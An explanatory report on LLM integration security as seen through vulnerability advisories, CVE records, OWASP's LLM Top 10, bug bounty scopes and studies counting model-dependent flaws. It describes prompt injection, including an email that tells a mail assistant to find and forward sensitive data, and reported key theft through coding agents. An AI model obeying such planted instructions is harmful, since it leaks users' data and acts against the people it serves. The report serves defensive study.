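# How developers secure LLM integrations: the evidence from vulnerability disclosures

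## What is an LLM integration, and how do its security flaws become public?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM integration is software that sends text to an LLM and displays the reply or acts on it. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants that edit files, and reporting tools that turn a manager's question into a database query. When the model chooses actions over several steps, the integration is an agent, and the functions it can call (such as a web request, a database query, or a shell command) are its tools. Many developers start from an agent framework, which is a library or platform, such as LangChain or Langflow, that supplies the common parts.

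A model on its own can only produce text. The software around it often has database passwords, access to someone's mailbox or permission to run code on a server. Mistakes in that software can give an attacker the same access. Developers disclose many of these mistakes in advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw, list the affected versions and usually give the fix. Advisories, bug bounty reports and audits are the main public evidence of how developers secure LLM integrations.

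### The path of a request

An assistant that summarises incoming email is one example of an LLM integration. It comes from *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers. The assistant's requests would follow the path that *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues, describes for agents in general.

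The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. This request can itself be untrusted, because on a public service the user may be an attacker. The software adds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Many agents also add documents from a reference store, a step called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Anyone who can place a file in that store can also get text into the model's input.

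All of this goes to the model, which replies with text. The reply might be a finished summary, but at this stage it is more likely to be a request to run a tool, giving the name of the mail-reading function and its arguments. A part of the software called the parser extracts the tool name and arguments from the reply, and then the software, not the model, runs the tool to open the mailbox. This is the first action that reaches outside the system. In other agents, the action might be changing a database, sending a web request, or running code on the server.

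The software adds the tool's result, here the text of the emails, to the model's context for the next round. Emails are a mail assistant's widest entry point, because anyone who knows the address can send one. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the software displays. The display is also an exit point, because a web browser will run any script that reaches the page unescaped.

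Shen and colleagues sorted 221 flaws from 50 popular open-source agent applications by the component where each arose. Most were in the components that take in text or carry out actions, with 95 in the user interface and 68 in the tools. Another 29 were in the display of results, and only three were in the component that handles the model itself.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

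Developers solved a similar problem for databases long ago with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's value separately, so the database treats the value as data whatever it contains. Models lack this separation, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, an article from a software vendor. The system prompt, the user's message, the retrieved documents and the tool results all reach a model as one stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.

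Developers can put labels around a document, and the company that trains a model can train it to give labelled text less authority. But the labels are tokens too, and training only makes the model tend to treat labelled text this way. The software doesn't enforce it, so training can make failures rarer but can't rule them out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP now advises developers to assume that the boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

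Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker doesn't need to use the application. In OWASP's mail example, the user only asks for a summary, but an email from a stranger contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it.

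OWASP's definition is wider. It covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user, so a count based on OWASP's category may include cases with no attacker.

### Who is responsible for what

Besides a fooled model, the mail attack needs a tool that can send mail, an account with permission to send it, and software that sends it without the user's approval. OWASP suggests removing any of these three, and a different person is responsible for each. The maintainer who wrote the mail tool could have left out the sending function, or the application developer could have picked a tool without one. Whoever set up the credentials, often the deployer, could have connected to the mail service with read-only permission. And if the developer had built in a review step, the user could have refused to send the message.

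The chain of responsibility starts with the model provider, which trains and supplies the model. Maintainers build open-source frameworks and applications on top of models and choose the default settings. Application developers assemble products from these parts, write the system prompt and decide which tools the model can call. Deployers install and configure the product, give it credentials, decide who can reach it over the network, and apply updates. Users bring their own data and accounts, and approve actions where the software requires it. One organisation may fill several of these roles. Maintainers and application developers are both downstream developers, meaning they build on a model that someone else supplies.

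A provider can make injection less likely to succeed, but it cannot remove excess permissions from a customer's database account. Google therefore directs its guidance on over-powerful agents, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, at app developers. An AI working group of the CVE Program, which maintains the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, similarly told the programme's board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models, according to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

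Where a fault sits in the chain affects whether anyone records it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an insecure default setting should normally count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented, non-default setting that an authorised user switches on should not. If a framework ships with its login check off, the maintainer probably has a vulnerability to fix. If a deployer turns the same check off despite a clear warning, the CVE catalogue will usually have no entry, even though an attacker can get in in both cases.

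European law draws a comparable line. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products but not how someone deploys an agent, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

### From private report to public record

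A CVE is an identifier for a flaw in the CVE Program's catalogue. To qualify, the flaw must be in a product, and someone must be able to exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The person who finds a flaw typically reports it privately to the supplier, which for open-source software means the maintainer. The CVE Program prescribes no single procedure, but its rules list the usual elements: an embargo on publishing the details while the supplier prepares a fix, then a coordinated disclosure date and an advisory. Advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, have structured fields for the affected package, version range, severity and any identifiers (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*).

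Organisations called numbering authorities assign CVE identifiers, each within an agreed scope. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that there were more than 530 of these authorities. Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. GitHub is also a numbering authority, and by August it had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026. If a supplier is not a numbering authority and refuses to request an identifier, or never answers, the finder can apply to MITRE, the non-profit that manages the programme and acts as a numbering authority of last resort.

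Events do not always come in this order. An advisory may include a CVE before the catalogue has published its record. In *Contacting the CVE Program*, MITRE asks readers to report this delay. Suppliers also sometimes dispute a record after it appears. Developers fix some flaws silently and never publish them in any database, so Shen and colleagues also searched GitHub issues, the public threads where users report problems.

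Prompt injection is hard to classify under the rules. They advise against counting a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. On a plain reading, text that gets past an injection filter would often not qualify, but a tool that then runs the resulting command unchecked might well. The programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when such cases should receive a CVE.

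### What CWE and CVSS add

Most records also have a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types. For example, the advisory for a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software, is labeled CWE-94, code injection. The label correctly identifies the coding mistake, but Shifat and colleagues observe that an attack would run through prompt templates and model-generated content, which the label doesn't record. GitHub's form has no other field for this, so researchers who want to know whether a model played a part must read each advisory and judge for themselves.

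The CWE list has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but few records cite it. In November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 such records. Labels can also be wrong or missing. Shen and colleagues found a code injection flaw labelled as missing authorisation, and they reclassified all 221 flaws by hand, merging 58 CWE labels into 14 types.

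The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need beforehand and how much damage they can do. In Shen and colleagues' sample, the mean score was 7.89, and 74.1% of the flaws were rated high or critical. Code injection averaged 9.24. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, averaged 6.73. These scores don't measure how likely an attack is, and they cannot account for which mailbox or database a particular deployer has connected.

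### Bounties, audits and scans

The flaws people find depend on who is looking and why. In a bug bounty, a company names certain products, invites outsiders to report flaws in them, and pays for valid reports. A report can become a CVE. For example, CIRCL lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that GitLab credits to a researcher on the bounty site HackerOne. But many bounty reports stay private, and the number submitted depends partly on how much the company pays.

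In a commissioned audit, a client contracts and pays specialists to examine an agreed part of its system for a fixed time. The client usually decides whether to publish the result. Auditors can look at design and configuration as well as code, so they may report weaknesses that would never receive a CVE.

Research scans apply one method to many projects rather than examining a few in depth. Because the number of projects scanned is known, a scan can establish what share of them contain a given mistake, which advisories alone cannot do. But a scan finds only what its method recognises, and someone has to remove the false alarms.

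AI models now do much of this searching. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models discover, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary status. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference that inaccurate AI-generated reports had flooded maintainers in the first four months of 2026. She said most later reports were valid, but the inaccurate ones had become harder to spot. A rise in advisories during 2026 may therefore be due as much to more searching as to worse code.

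### The OWASP list of risks

CWE describes coding mistakes. Many researchers use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications for the risks that come from connecting a model to other software. The table summarizes the definitions in the 2025 edition, which Shifat and colleagues used to label a sample of advisories, and adds each risk's place in the edition that has since replaced it.

| Risk (2025 name) | Meaning | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
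|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input pushes the model beyond its intended controls | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of confidential or personal data | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or embedding data | 4 | 5 |
| Improper output handling | Use of model output without checks | 5 | 10 |
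| Excessive agency | Too much autonomy or permission for the model | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of sensitive content in the system prompt | 7 | 8, as "hidden context exposure" |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how retrieval systems store and search text | 8 | 9 |
| Misinformation | False output that looks credible | 9 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or money | 10 | 6 |

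Improper output handling and excessive agency are easy to confuse. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes a model's reply unchecked into a system shell, web page, database query, file path or email template. Each destination has its own conventional flaw, such as command execution in a shell or cross-site scripting in a web page. Excessive agency concerns how much the model can do. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality (a document reader that can also delete), excessive permissions (a database account that can write when the task only requires reading) and excessive autonomy (deletion without confirmation). Excessive agency can cause harm even without an attacker, if the model makes a mistake.

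Supply chain risk comes from components that the developer did not write. Installing a package also installs its dependencies, and a single faulty package can affect thousands of projects. An LLM integration also depends on models, datasets and third-party tools.

The categories overlap by design, because one attack may begin with injection and succeed through excessive agency. Shifat and colleagues gave more than one label to 37 of the 100 advisories they examined.

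OWASP (2026) published the new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. Earlier rankings were based on expert judgement. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and the rest to 6,639 classified incidents from public vulnerability databases. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and the vote and the incident data clearly agreed on that risk. Improper output handling fell to last, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover, for example, chat programs that can leak data by automatically fetching outside content named in a reply.

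Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams defending hard against prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because an injection that leads to code execution can easily be recorded as code execution instead of prompt injection.

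OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for systems in which the model acts using its own tools and memory. Most research on disclosures so far uses the 2025 LLM list, but OWASP has since renumbered the categories. LLM06, for example, was excessive agency in 2025 and is now unbounded consumption.

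## How well do disclosures reflect what developers do?

An advisory exists only if a developer makes a mistake, someone finds it and someone publishes it. Outsiders see only the number of advisories, which can rise because a project's code got worse, because more people started examining it, or because its maintainers began publishing advisories for flaws they used to fix silently.

An invented example shows how misleading advisory counts can be. Two agent frameworks each contain 100 flaws. Auditors spend a month on the first and find 50, and its maintainer fixes and publishes 45. Hardly anyone examines the second. Users happen to find five flaws, and its maintainer publishes two. The first framework has over 20 times as many advisories, but its latest version is safer to install.

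### What a count can support

An accurate advisory proves that a mistake occurred in software that people could install. If the same mistake appears in many unrelated projects, one team's carelessness can't explain it. The number of published flaws is a minimum, because others may be undiscovered or unpublished. An advisory that describes a fix is also evidence of how developers fixed that flaw, even if many others remain hidden.

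The mix of flaw types is less reliable because some types are easier to find than others. If all types were equally easy to find, the proportions would be right even if people missed most flaws. A scanner that traces user input into a database query, for example, will find injection flaws but may overlook a missing permission check. If one type makes up 30% of advisories, that share partly reflects how people searched. Advisory forms also don't record whether a model played a part.

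Advisory counts can't show what share of projects contain a given mistake, though a scan of projects can. The counts also can't rank projects by security, because a project with no advisories may have careful developers, or researchers may not have examined it. A rising count doesn't by itself show that code is getting worse.

### One audit and a wider rise

In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa counted GitHub-reviewed advisories from January to June 2026 for packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. There were 1,352, excluding those later withdrawn. The share that affected AI tools rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. The AI tools category is wider than LLM integrations, since it includes packages such as MLflow, which developers use to manage machine-learning experiments.

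Costa wrote the analysis for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database, and it ends with a pitch for that product. The data are public, so anyone can check the counts, but Safety gains if readers conclude that the free sources are inadequate.

PraisonAI, an agent framework distributed as three packages, had 120 of the 347 AI advisories, about a third. Of those, 38 came out on 18 June. Many of the project's advisories trace input through the code to a dangerous function, line by line and in much the same format. Costa infers that someone audited the framework systematically, but could not tell from the records whether an AI system did the work.

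The next-largest AI project with several packages, LangChain and its relatives, had six advisories. The data don't measure how hard people looked for vulnerabilities in each project, so the counts don't show that PraisonAI is 20 times less secure than LangChain. All 120 PraisonAI advisories list a fixed version, so the burst of publications probably left the framework safer.

When Costa excluded PraisonAI, monthly AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects. One audit therefore can't explain the whole trend, though more searching across all 20 projects might. The jump from 16% to 34% that Costa reports is for the full data, including PraisonAI.

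A package can have many advisories but few serious ones. The web library aiohttp had 29 advisories, only 3% of them rated high or critical in severity, and the document library pypdf had 26, none rated that high. For PraisonAI, 83% were rated high or critical. To see whether poorly documented advisories were inflating the AI counts, Costa checked 261 advisories from the seven AI packages with the most. Of these, 96% named a fixed version, and only five had no fixed version, no link to the fix and no supplier's advisory. Costa read those five and judged them legitimate. The check covered only documentation, so it can't confirm that an attacker could exploit each flaw.

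### Advisories without a CVE

Costa also found that 167 of the 1,352 advisories had no CVE. The share was higher for AI tools (69 of 347, or 20%) than for other packages (98 of 1,005, or 10%), so a security team that tracks only CVEs would miss one in five of the AI advisories.

This affects research less than it may seem to. Counting only advisories with a CVE would lower the AI share for the half-year from 26% to 23%. One project, PraisonAI, could also account for much of the gap between AI tools and other packages if its maintainers or auditors seldom requested CVEs. Costa left PraisonAI out of the growth figures but not out of these.

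### More people and machines are searching

The rise in disclosures goes far beyond AI tools. In their review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole CVE catalogue as of 31 October 2026. The CVE Program's numbering authorities published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The near-tripling of AI advisories that Costa reported between January and June may largely be part of this general rise, though the periods differ.

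The best evidence that people are searching more for flaws comes from old code. Lbath and colleagues looked at serious flaws that they could date as at least ten years old. From July to October 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month as in 2025. Developers wrote that code by 2016, so a recent decline in coding standards can't explain the rise. However, the age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of others. Old flaws' share of the dated records also rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points, so newer code may have contributed to the surge too.

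AI systems could plausibly be doing much of this searching. Lbath and colleagues reviewed published evidence of how these systems perform on real software and concluded that agents can now find and confirm vulnerabilities without human help. The best are about as accurate as experts, even when they run on models that anyone can download. CVE records that credit an AI system rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which accounts for only about 4% of the total increase. That share is a minimum because few records name the tool used to find the vulnerability, and Lbath and colleagues do not determine the true share.

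In 2026, 70% of credits for finding vulnerabilities went to people or organisations that had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. The share had fallen every year since 2022, so the rise is indirect evidence that something made discovery easier for newcomers. However, only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and someone credited for the first time may already be an experienced vulnerability researcher.

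Records that suppliers and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Six numbering authorities, including GitHub and Microsoft, accounted for two-thirds of the overall increase. A well-funded supplier that scans its own code can therefore publish many more advisories than a neglected project with worse code. A change of practice at GitHub alone could noticeably shift the totals for open-source agent frameworks.

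### Problems that never become advisories

Developers publicly discuss many problems that have no advisory. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tried to measure how many. They started from 687,653 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and followed links from the models' pages to code on GitHub. They then collected more than 2.2 million discussions and issue reports from the two sites.

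Only about 1% of these posts contained an obvious term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". Nguyen and colleagues labelled several hundred posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to recognise security discussions that lacked such words. This helped them identify 312,868 security posts, 14% of the total, in more than 4,600 projects. They could link only 320 of these posts to a CVE.

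The ratio of nearly a thousand to one overstates what the CVE catalogue is missing. Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of the posts and found that 13.3% weren't about security. Their definition of security also includes accidents that make a system unavailable. The most common group of problems in the sample, present in 35% of posts, was incompatible files, frameworks or packages, which can crash a program but often don't help an attacker. Many other posts concerned a known flaw in somebody else's package. Several posts can also describe the same event. After attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into the Ultralytics model package, users of several projects that depended on it reported the problem separately.

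Still, differences in definition can't easily explain a gap this wide. Even if nine in ten of the posts were irrelevant or duplicates, about 31,000 would remain. Some posts describe problems that the CVE rules tend to leave out. In one thread, a developer warned that users of ComfyUI, a tool for generating images, had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet by switching on a network option they didn't understand. An attacker could have taken over those machines, but the users had chosen the setting themselves. Advisories are probably worst at capturing this kind of mistake by deployers.

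Other flaws are reported to the maintainer but not made public, at least for a time. Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 vulnerability reports straight to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of them, or 5%. Maintainers had fixed 25% of another 1,871 that a security firm reviewed first. The two groups may also differ in severity and age, so the firm's review may not explain the gap. Many of the unfixed flaws are probably not public yet because of the usual embargo.

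### What bug bounties pay for

Bounty rules affect both what people look for and what gets published. The large companies mostly pay for the damage a prompt injection does, not for the injection itself.

Press reports appear to disagree on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the scheme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its content rules). But heise's *Google* lists some prompt injections among the bugs that qualify, including a manipulated calendar entry that opens the victim's smart shutters. The reports could both be right if Google generally excludes prompt injection but pays when it leads to a listed harm, such as a change to the victim's account.

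The table compares this with Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, and GitHub's and Anthropic's programmes.

| Programme | What a report on prompt injection must show | Examples of what is out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | An injection that the victim can't see and that changes the state of their account or a linked product | Jailbreaks and alignment issues |
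| Microsoft, Copilot | A security impact on someone other than the attacker | Leaks of the system prompt; a model that only pretends to run code |
| OpenAI, agents | A victim's agent that takes a harmful action or leaks sensitive data, in at least half of attempts | Jailbreaks |
| GitHub, Copilot agent | An agent that reaches outside its assigned repository, or changes that land without the required review | Flaws in Copilot features that Microsoft maintains |
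| Anthropic | A flaw in infrastructure or code, the general scope of the programme | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |

The conditions are reasonable for companies that want reports they can act on. For example, a user who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has harmed nobody else. But some of the rules also exclude real risks. OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes an attack that works one time in ten, yet an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

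Microsoft's awards may also affect how finders describe a flaw. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the heading closest to prompt injection, and up to $30,000 for code injection. If a report fits several headings, the finder gets the highest award. Someone who uses prompt injection to run code therefore has a good reason to emphasise the code execution. This may be another reason prompt injection ranked so low in the incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list.

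These schemes often don't cover mistakes by downstream developers. Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude flaws in applications that users create. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran for a month in early 2026, excluded user-created agents with an "insecure design or implementation". An unsafe agent built by a customer may contain the kind of mistake this report examines, but bounty hunters could not receive an award under that bounty for finding it.

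### Bounties for open-source software are shrinking

For several years, Huntr was a bounty platform for open-source software, with a focus on AI. An April 2025 version of Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* offered money to people who found flaws and to maintainers who fixed them. Huntr also reserved the right to overrule a maintainer who decided against issuing a CVE, so some flaws in AI software may be in the CVE catalogue only because Huntr used that right.

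The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Huntr in July 2025, and the platform is now replacing its open-source bounties with competitions to attack AI systems in set challenges. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, had already announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports from Huntr, because it was receiving far more of them and their quality had dropped sharply.

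Google also stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, which covers projects such as the Go programming language, on 1 October 2026. It blamed automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had already tightened the rules in March. Some of the reports it received then described real mistakes in code that could never run (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). After a similar surge in reports, GitHub instead split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

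These complaints are compatible with the evidence that AI systems can match experts. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of valid reports ranged from about 5% at the data-transfer tool curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Validity seems to depend largely on whether anyone checks a finding before sending it. If the closures mean fewer people get paid to report flaws in open-source AI software, the number of advisories could fall in 2027 without any improvement in the code.

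### When a flaw in a hosted service gets a CVE

An advisory is mainly useful for telling people to update. When a company runs a product on its own servers, it can fix a flaw for every customer without anyone installing an update. The flaw can still receive a CVE, but the company has less reason to issue one. If the company is also the CVE numbering authority for the product, it makes the first decision on whether to assign one.

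A bounty payment doesn't guarantee a public record either. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that attackers could use prompt injection to steal access keys through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

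The tools in these cases work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on customers' code, so the affected software was only partly hosted. The Next Web points out that, without advisories, users of older versions were unaware of the risk. The usual argument for skipping an advisory, that users of hosted software have nothing to update, was weak here because these users did.

A low number of advisories is even weaker evidence of security for a commercial assistant than for an open-source framework. If the maintainer of an open-source framework fixes a flaw without announcing it, the change is still visible in the code. Outsiders usually can't see a hosted product's code or its fixes, so they learn of a flaw only if the company or the finder discloses it.

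## Which mistakes recur, and how many depend on the model?

Most published flaws in LLM integrations are mistakes that web developers were making long before language models existed. The software runs untrusted input as code, opens a file named by an untrusted user, or never checks who is making a request. A minority of flaws are model-dependent, meaning an attacker can exploit them only through the model's behaviour. Estimates of that minority range from about 1% to 37%, mostly because researchers counted different software.

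### The leading mistakes in agent applications

Shen and colleagues chose their 50 agent applications by popularity. They searched GitHub for "llm agent", added projects from two curated lists and dropped any with fewer than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks). That left 123, of which they kept the 50 with the most stars. The 50 include frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex as well as finished products.

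Code injection was the most common of the 14 types, with 48 of the 221 flaws. It lets an attacker run their own code, an obvious danger in products that write and run code for their users. Path traversal came next, with 39. It occurs when software builds a file's location from someone's input in a way that lets that person reach files outside the intended folder. Another 35 were failures of authentication or authorisation, where the software doesn't properly check who someone is or what they may do. These three types make up 55% of the sample.

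Cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery accounted for 20 flaws each. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make the server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as a page on a company's internal network. Another 16 flaws allowed denial of service, where an attacker crashes the software or exhausts its resources. There were also 15 SQL injection flaws and seven command injection flaws.

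Code, SQL and command injection all happen because software passes untrusted text to something that treats it as instructions. Together they account for 70 flaws, or 32%. They also have the three highest mean severity scores in the sample. Code injection ranks first, followed by SQL injection (8.70) and command injection (8.32).

None of the 95 user-interface flaws had a cause specific to agents. In 34 cases the software let someone perform a privileged action without the necessary checks, and in 33 it trusted a file path or address that an outsider could control. The other 28 were assorted web flaws. Similarly, in 25 of the 29 display flaws, scripts reached the browser without a model being involved.

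In tools, by contrast, 52 of the 68 flaws arose because the software passed the model's output straight to a tool without adequate filtering, the most common single cause in the dataset. Another 15 arose because it did the same with a user's input. The remaining flaws were spread thinly over the other components.

### Familiar weaknesses in new packages

Shifat and colleagues studied advisories instead of projects. They collected 295 that were published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 and mention LLM-related terms such as "openai" or "langchain". The most frequent weakness label was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. Deserialisation rebuilds a program's data from a stored or transmitted form, and some formats allow hidden code to run in the process. The researchers found no new type of coding weakness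 specific to LLM software.

That result is partly due to the method, because CWE labels come from an existing list and someone who files an advisory will usually pick the nearest entry even if it fits badly. An advisory with no label would be better evidence of something new.

In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu examined 50 GitHub advisories, 21 for applications built around an LLM and 29 for inference frameworks, the software that runs models on a developer's own hardware. Of the 29 framework advisories, 15 had no CWE label. Some of these flaws involve features that ordinary software lacks, such as prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when two prompts begin the same way. The time saved can reveal something about another user's prompt.

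Even so, the consequences are familiar, such as crashes, memory errors and information leaked through timing. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues conclude that LLM software adds no entirely new class of vulnerability. Shifat and colleagues therefore seem right about the coding mistakes, although attackers can reach some of them by new routes.

To study those routes, Shifat and colleagues removed packages unrelated to LLMs, drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260 advisories, and labelled them with the OWASP risks. Supply chain risk applied to 44 of the 100, excessive agency to 20, prompt injection to 18, sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption to 17 each, and improper output handling to 12.

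Shifat and colleagues applied the label behind the 44% broadly, to weaknesses in the packages, plugins and connecting software that other developers build on. The figure doesn't mean that attackers had tampered with 44 packages. The most common coding mistakes under this label were ordinary ones, with command injection in nine advisories and missing authentication in six.

### Why the advisory form doesn't settle it

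GitHub's advisory form has no field for the model's part in an attack, and package names don't reliably show it. Of the 295 advisories Shifat and colleagues collected, 35 were for software with no real connection to LLMs, such as the content-management system Directus.

A vulnerability in LLM software doesn't necessarily depend on the model. One advisory for vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes unsafe deserialisation, which needn't involve anything the model produces.

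One weakness label, CWE-1426, comes close to recording the model's part in a vulnerability. It covers software that fails to validate the output of generative AI. It helps only if whoever files the advisory chooses it over a more familiar label such as code injection, and it is not among the ten most common labels in the 295 advisories.

### Forty-one flaws that need a model

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) set out to isolate the flaws that an attacker can't exploit without a model. They collected records from three vulnerability databases for the 230 open-source components listed on the bounty platform Huntr, and had 2,888 flaws after removing duplicates.

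Five security researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations, discussions and patches. Each labelled every flaw independently before the group settled disagreements. They traced the attacker's input through the software to determine whether the attack depended on the model doing something. A flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for language models, does not, because a malicious model file can run code while the program is loading it, before the model has produced any text.

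Only 41 of the 2,888 flaws needed the model to act. Another 75 were related to LLMs but didn't need the model to act, and Ma and colleagues judged the other 2,772 to be unrelated to LLMs.

In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or a formula that the model had written. Seven involved a database query written by the model, and another seven involved a model that chose a tool or filled in its arguments. The rest arose when software displayed the model's output (four) or parsed it (three). Just over half (51.2%) were rated critical. That is unsurprising, because about two-thirds were labeled as injection, which tends to score high with or without a model.

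### Why one study finds 37% and another 1.4%

Shen and colleagues classed 82 of the 221 flaws they studied (37.1%) as "agent-specific". That share is 26 times the 1.4% from Ma and colleagues, who found 41 flaws out of 2,888.

The two shares differ mostly because the collections differ in size. Shen and colleagues found twice as many model-related flaws as Ma and colleagues (82 against 41), but the totals differ by a factor of 13. If Shen and colleagues had found their 82 flaws in a collection as large as that of Ma and colleagues, the share would have been 2.8%.

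The totals differ because the datasets cover different kinds of projects. Shen and colleagues studied popular agent applications, whose main purpose is to let a model's output control tools. Huntr's list is much broader and includes general deep-learning frameworks, where a flaw might be in a numerical routine and have nothing to do with a language model. The share was also small in an earlier broad dataset that Ma and colleagues cite, which covered 3,373 components and in which only 11 of 1,229 flaws (0.9%) needed a model.

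The 41 flaws that need a model are 35.3% of the 116 that Ma and colleagues considered LLM-related. This share is very close to the figure from Shen and colleagues but only weakly confirms it. A flaw that needs a model is LLM-related by definition, so Ma and colleagues' screening kept all 41 while removing most of the ordinary flaws. Shen and colleagues did not screen their 221 flaws this way.

The definitions differ as well. Shen and colleagues call a flaw agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves prompt handling, document retrieval or the model. This includes some attacks that don't involve the model. In LlamaIndex, for instance, one retrieval component pasted a user's search text directly into a database command. This is a conventional injection flaw, but it counts as agent-specific because it occurred in document retrieval.

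The third column of the table uses Shen and colleagues' definition and adds up to their total of 82. The last column applies a narrower test to the same data, counting only the flaws whose listed cause mentions the model's output.

| Component | Flaws | Agent-specific | Cause mentions model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools | 68 | 52 | 52 |
| Display of results | 29 | 3 | 3 |
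| Document retrieval | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Parser | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Prompt handling | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model handling | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Outside the application | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 221 | 82 | 63 |

The narrower test lowers the share from 37.1% to 28.5%. A few of the 19 excluded flaws may also need the model, so the true share under a strict definition could be slightly higher. The definition explains only a small part of the gap.

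Doubtful cases explain little of the difference between the two studies. Ma and colleagues counted a flaw as model-dependent only if there was sufficient evidence, so 41 is best read as a minimum, whereas Shen and colleagues assigned every flaw a location and a cause. But even if all 75 of the other LLM-related flaws had depended on the model, the model-dependent share of the larger collection would have risen only to 4%.

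Ma and colleagues searched more than four times as many projects but found 41 model-dependent flaws, fewer than the 63 left by the narrower test. A larger total can explain a lower percentage but not a lower count. Some popular agent applications may be missing from Huntr's list. Shen and colleagues also used GitHub issues, and the exclusion of doubtful cases will have removed some more flaws. Matching the two datasets flaw by flaw would show how much each of these contributes to the difference.

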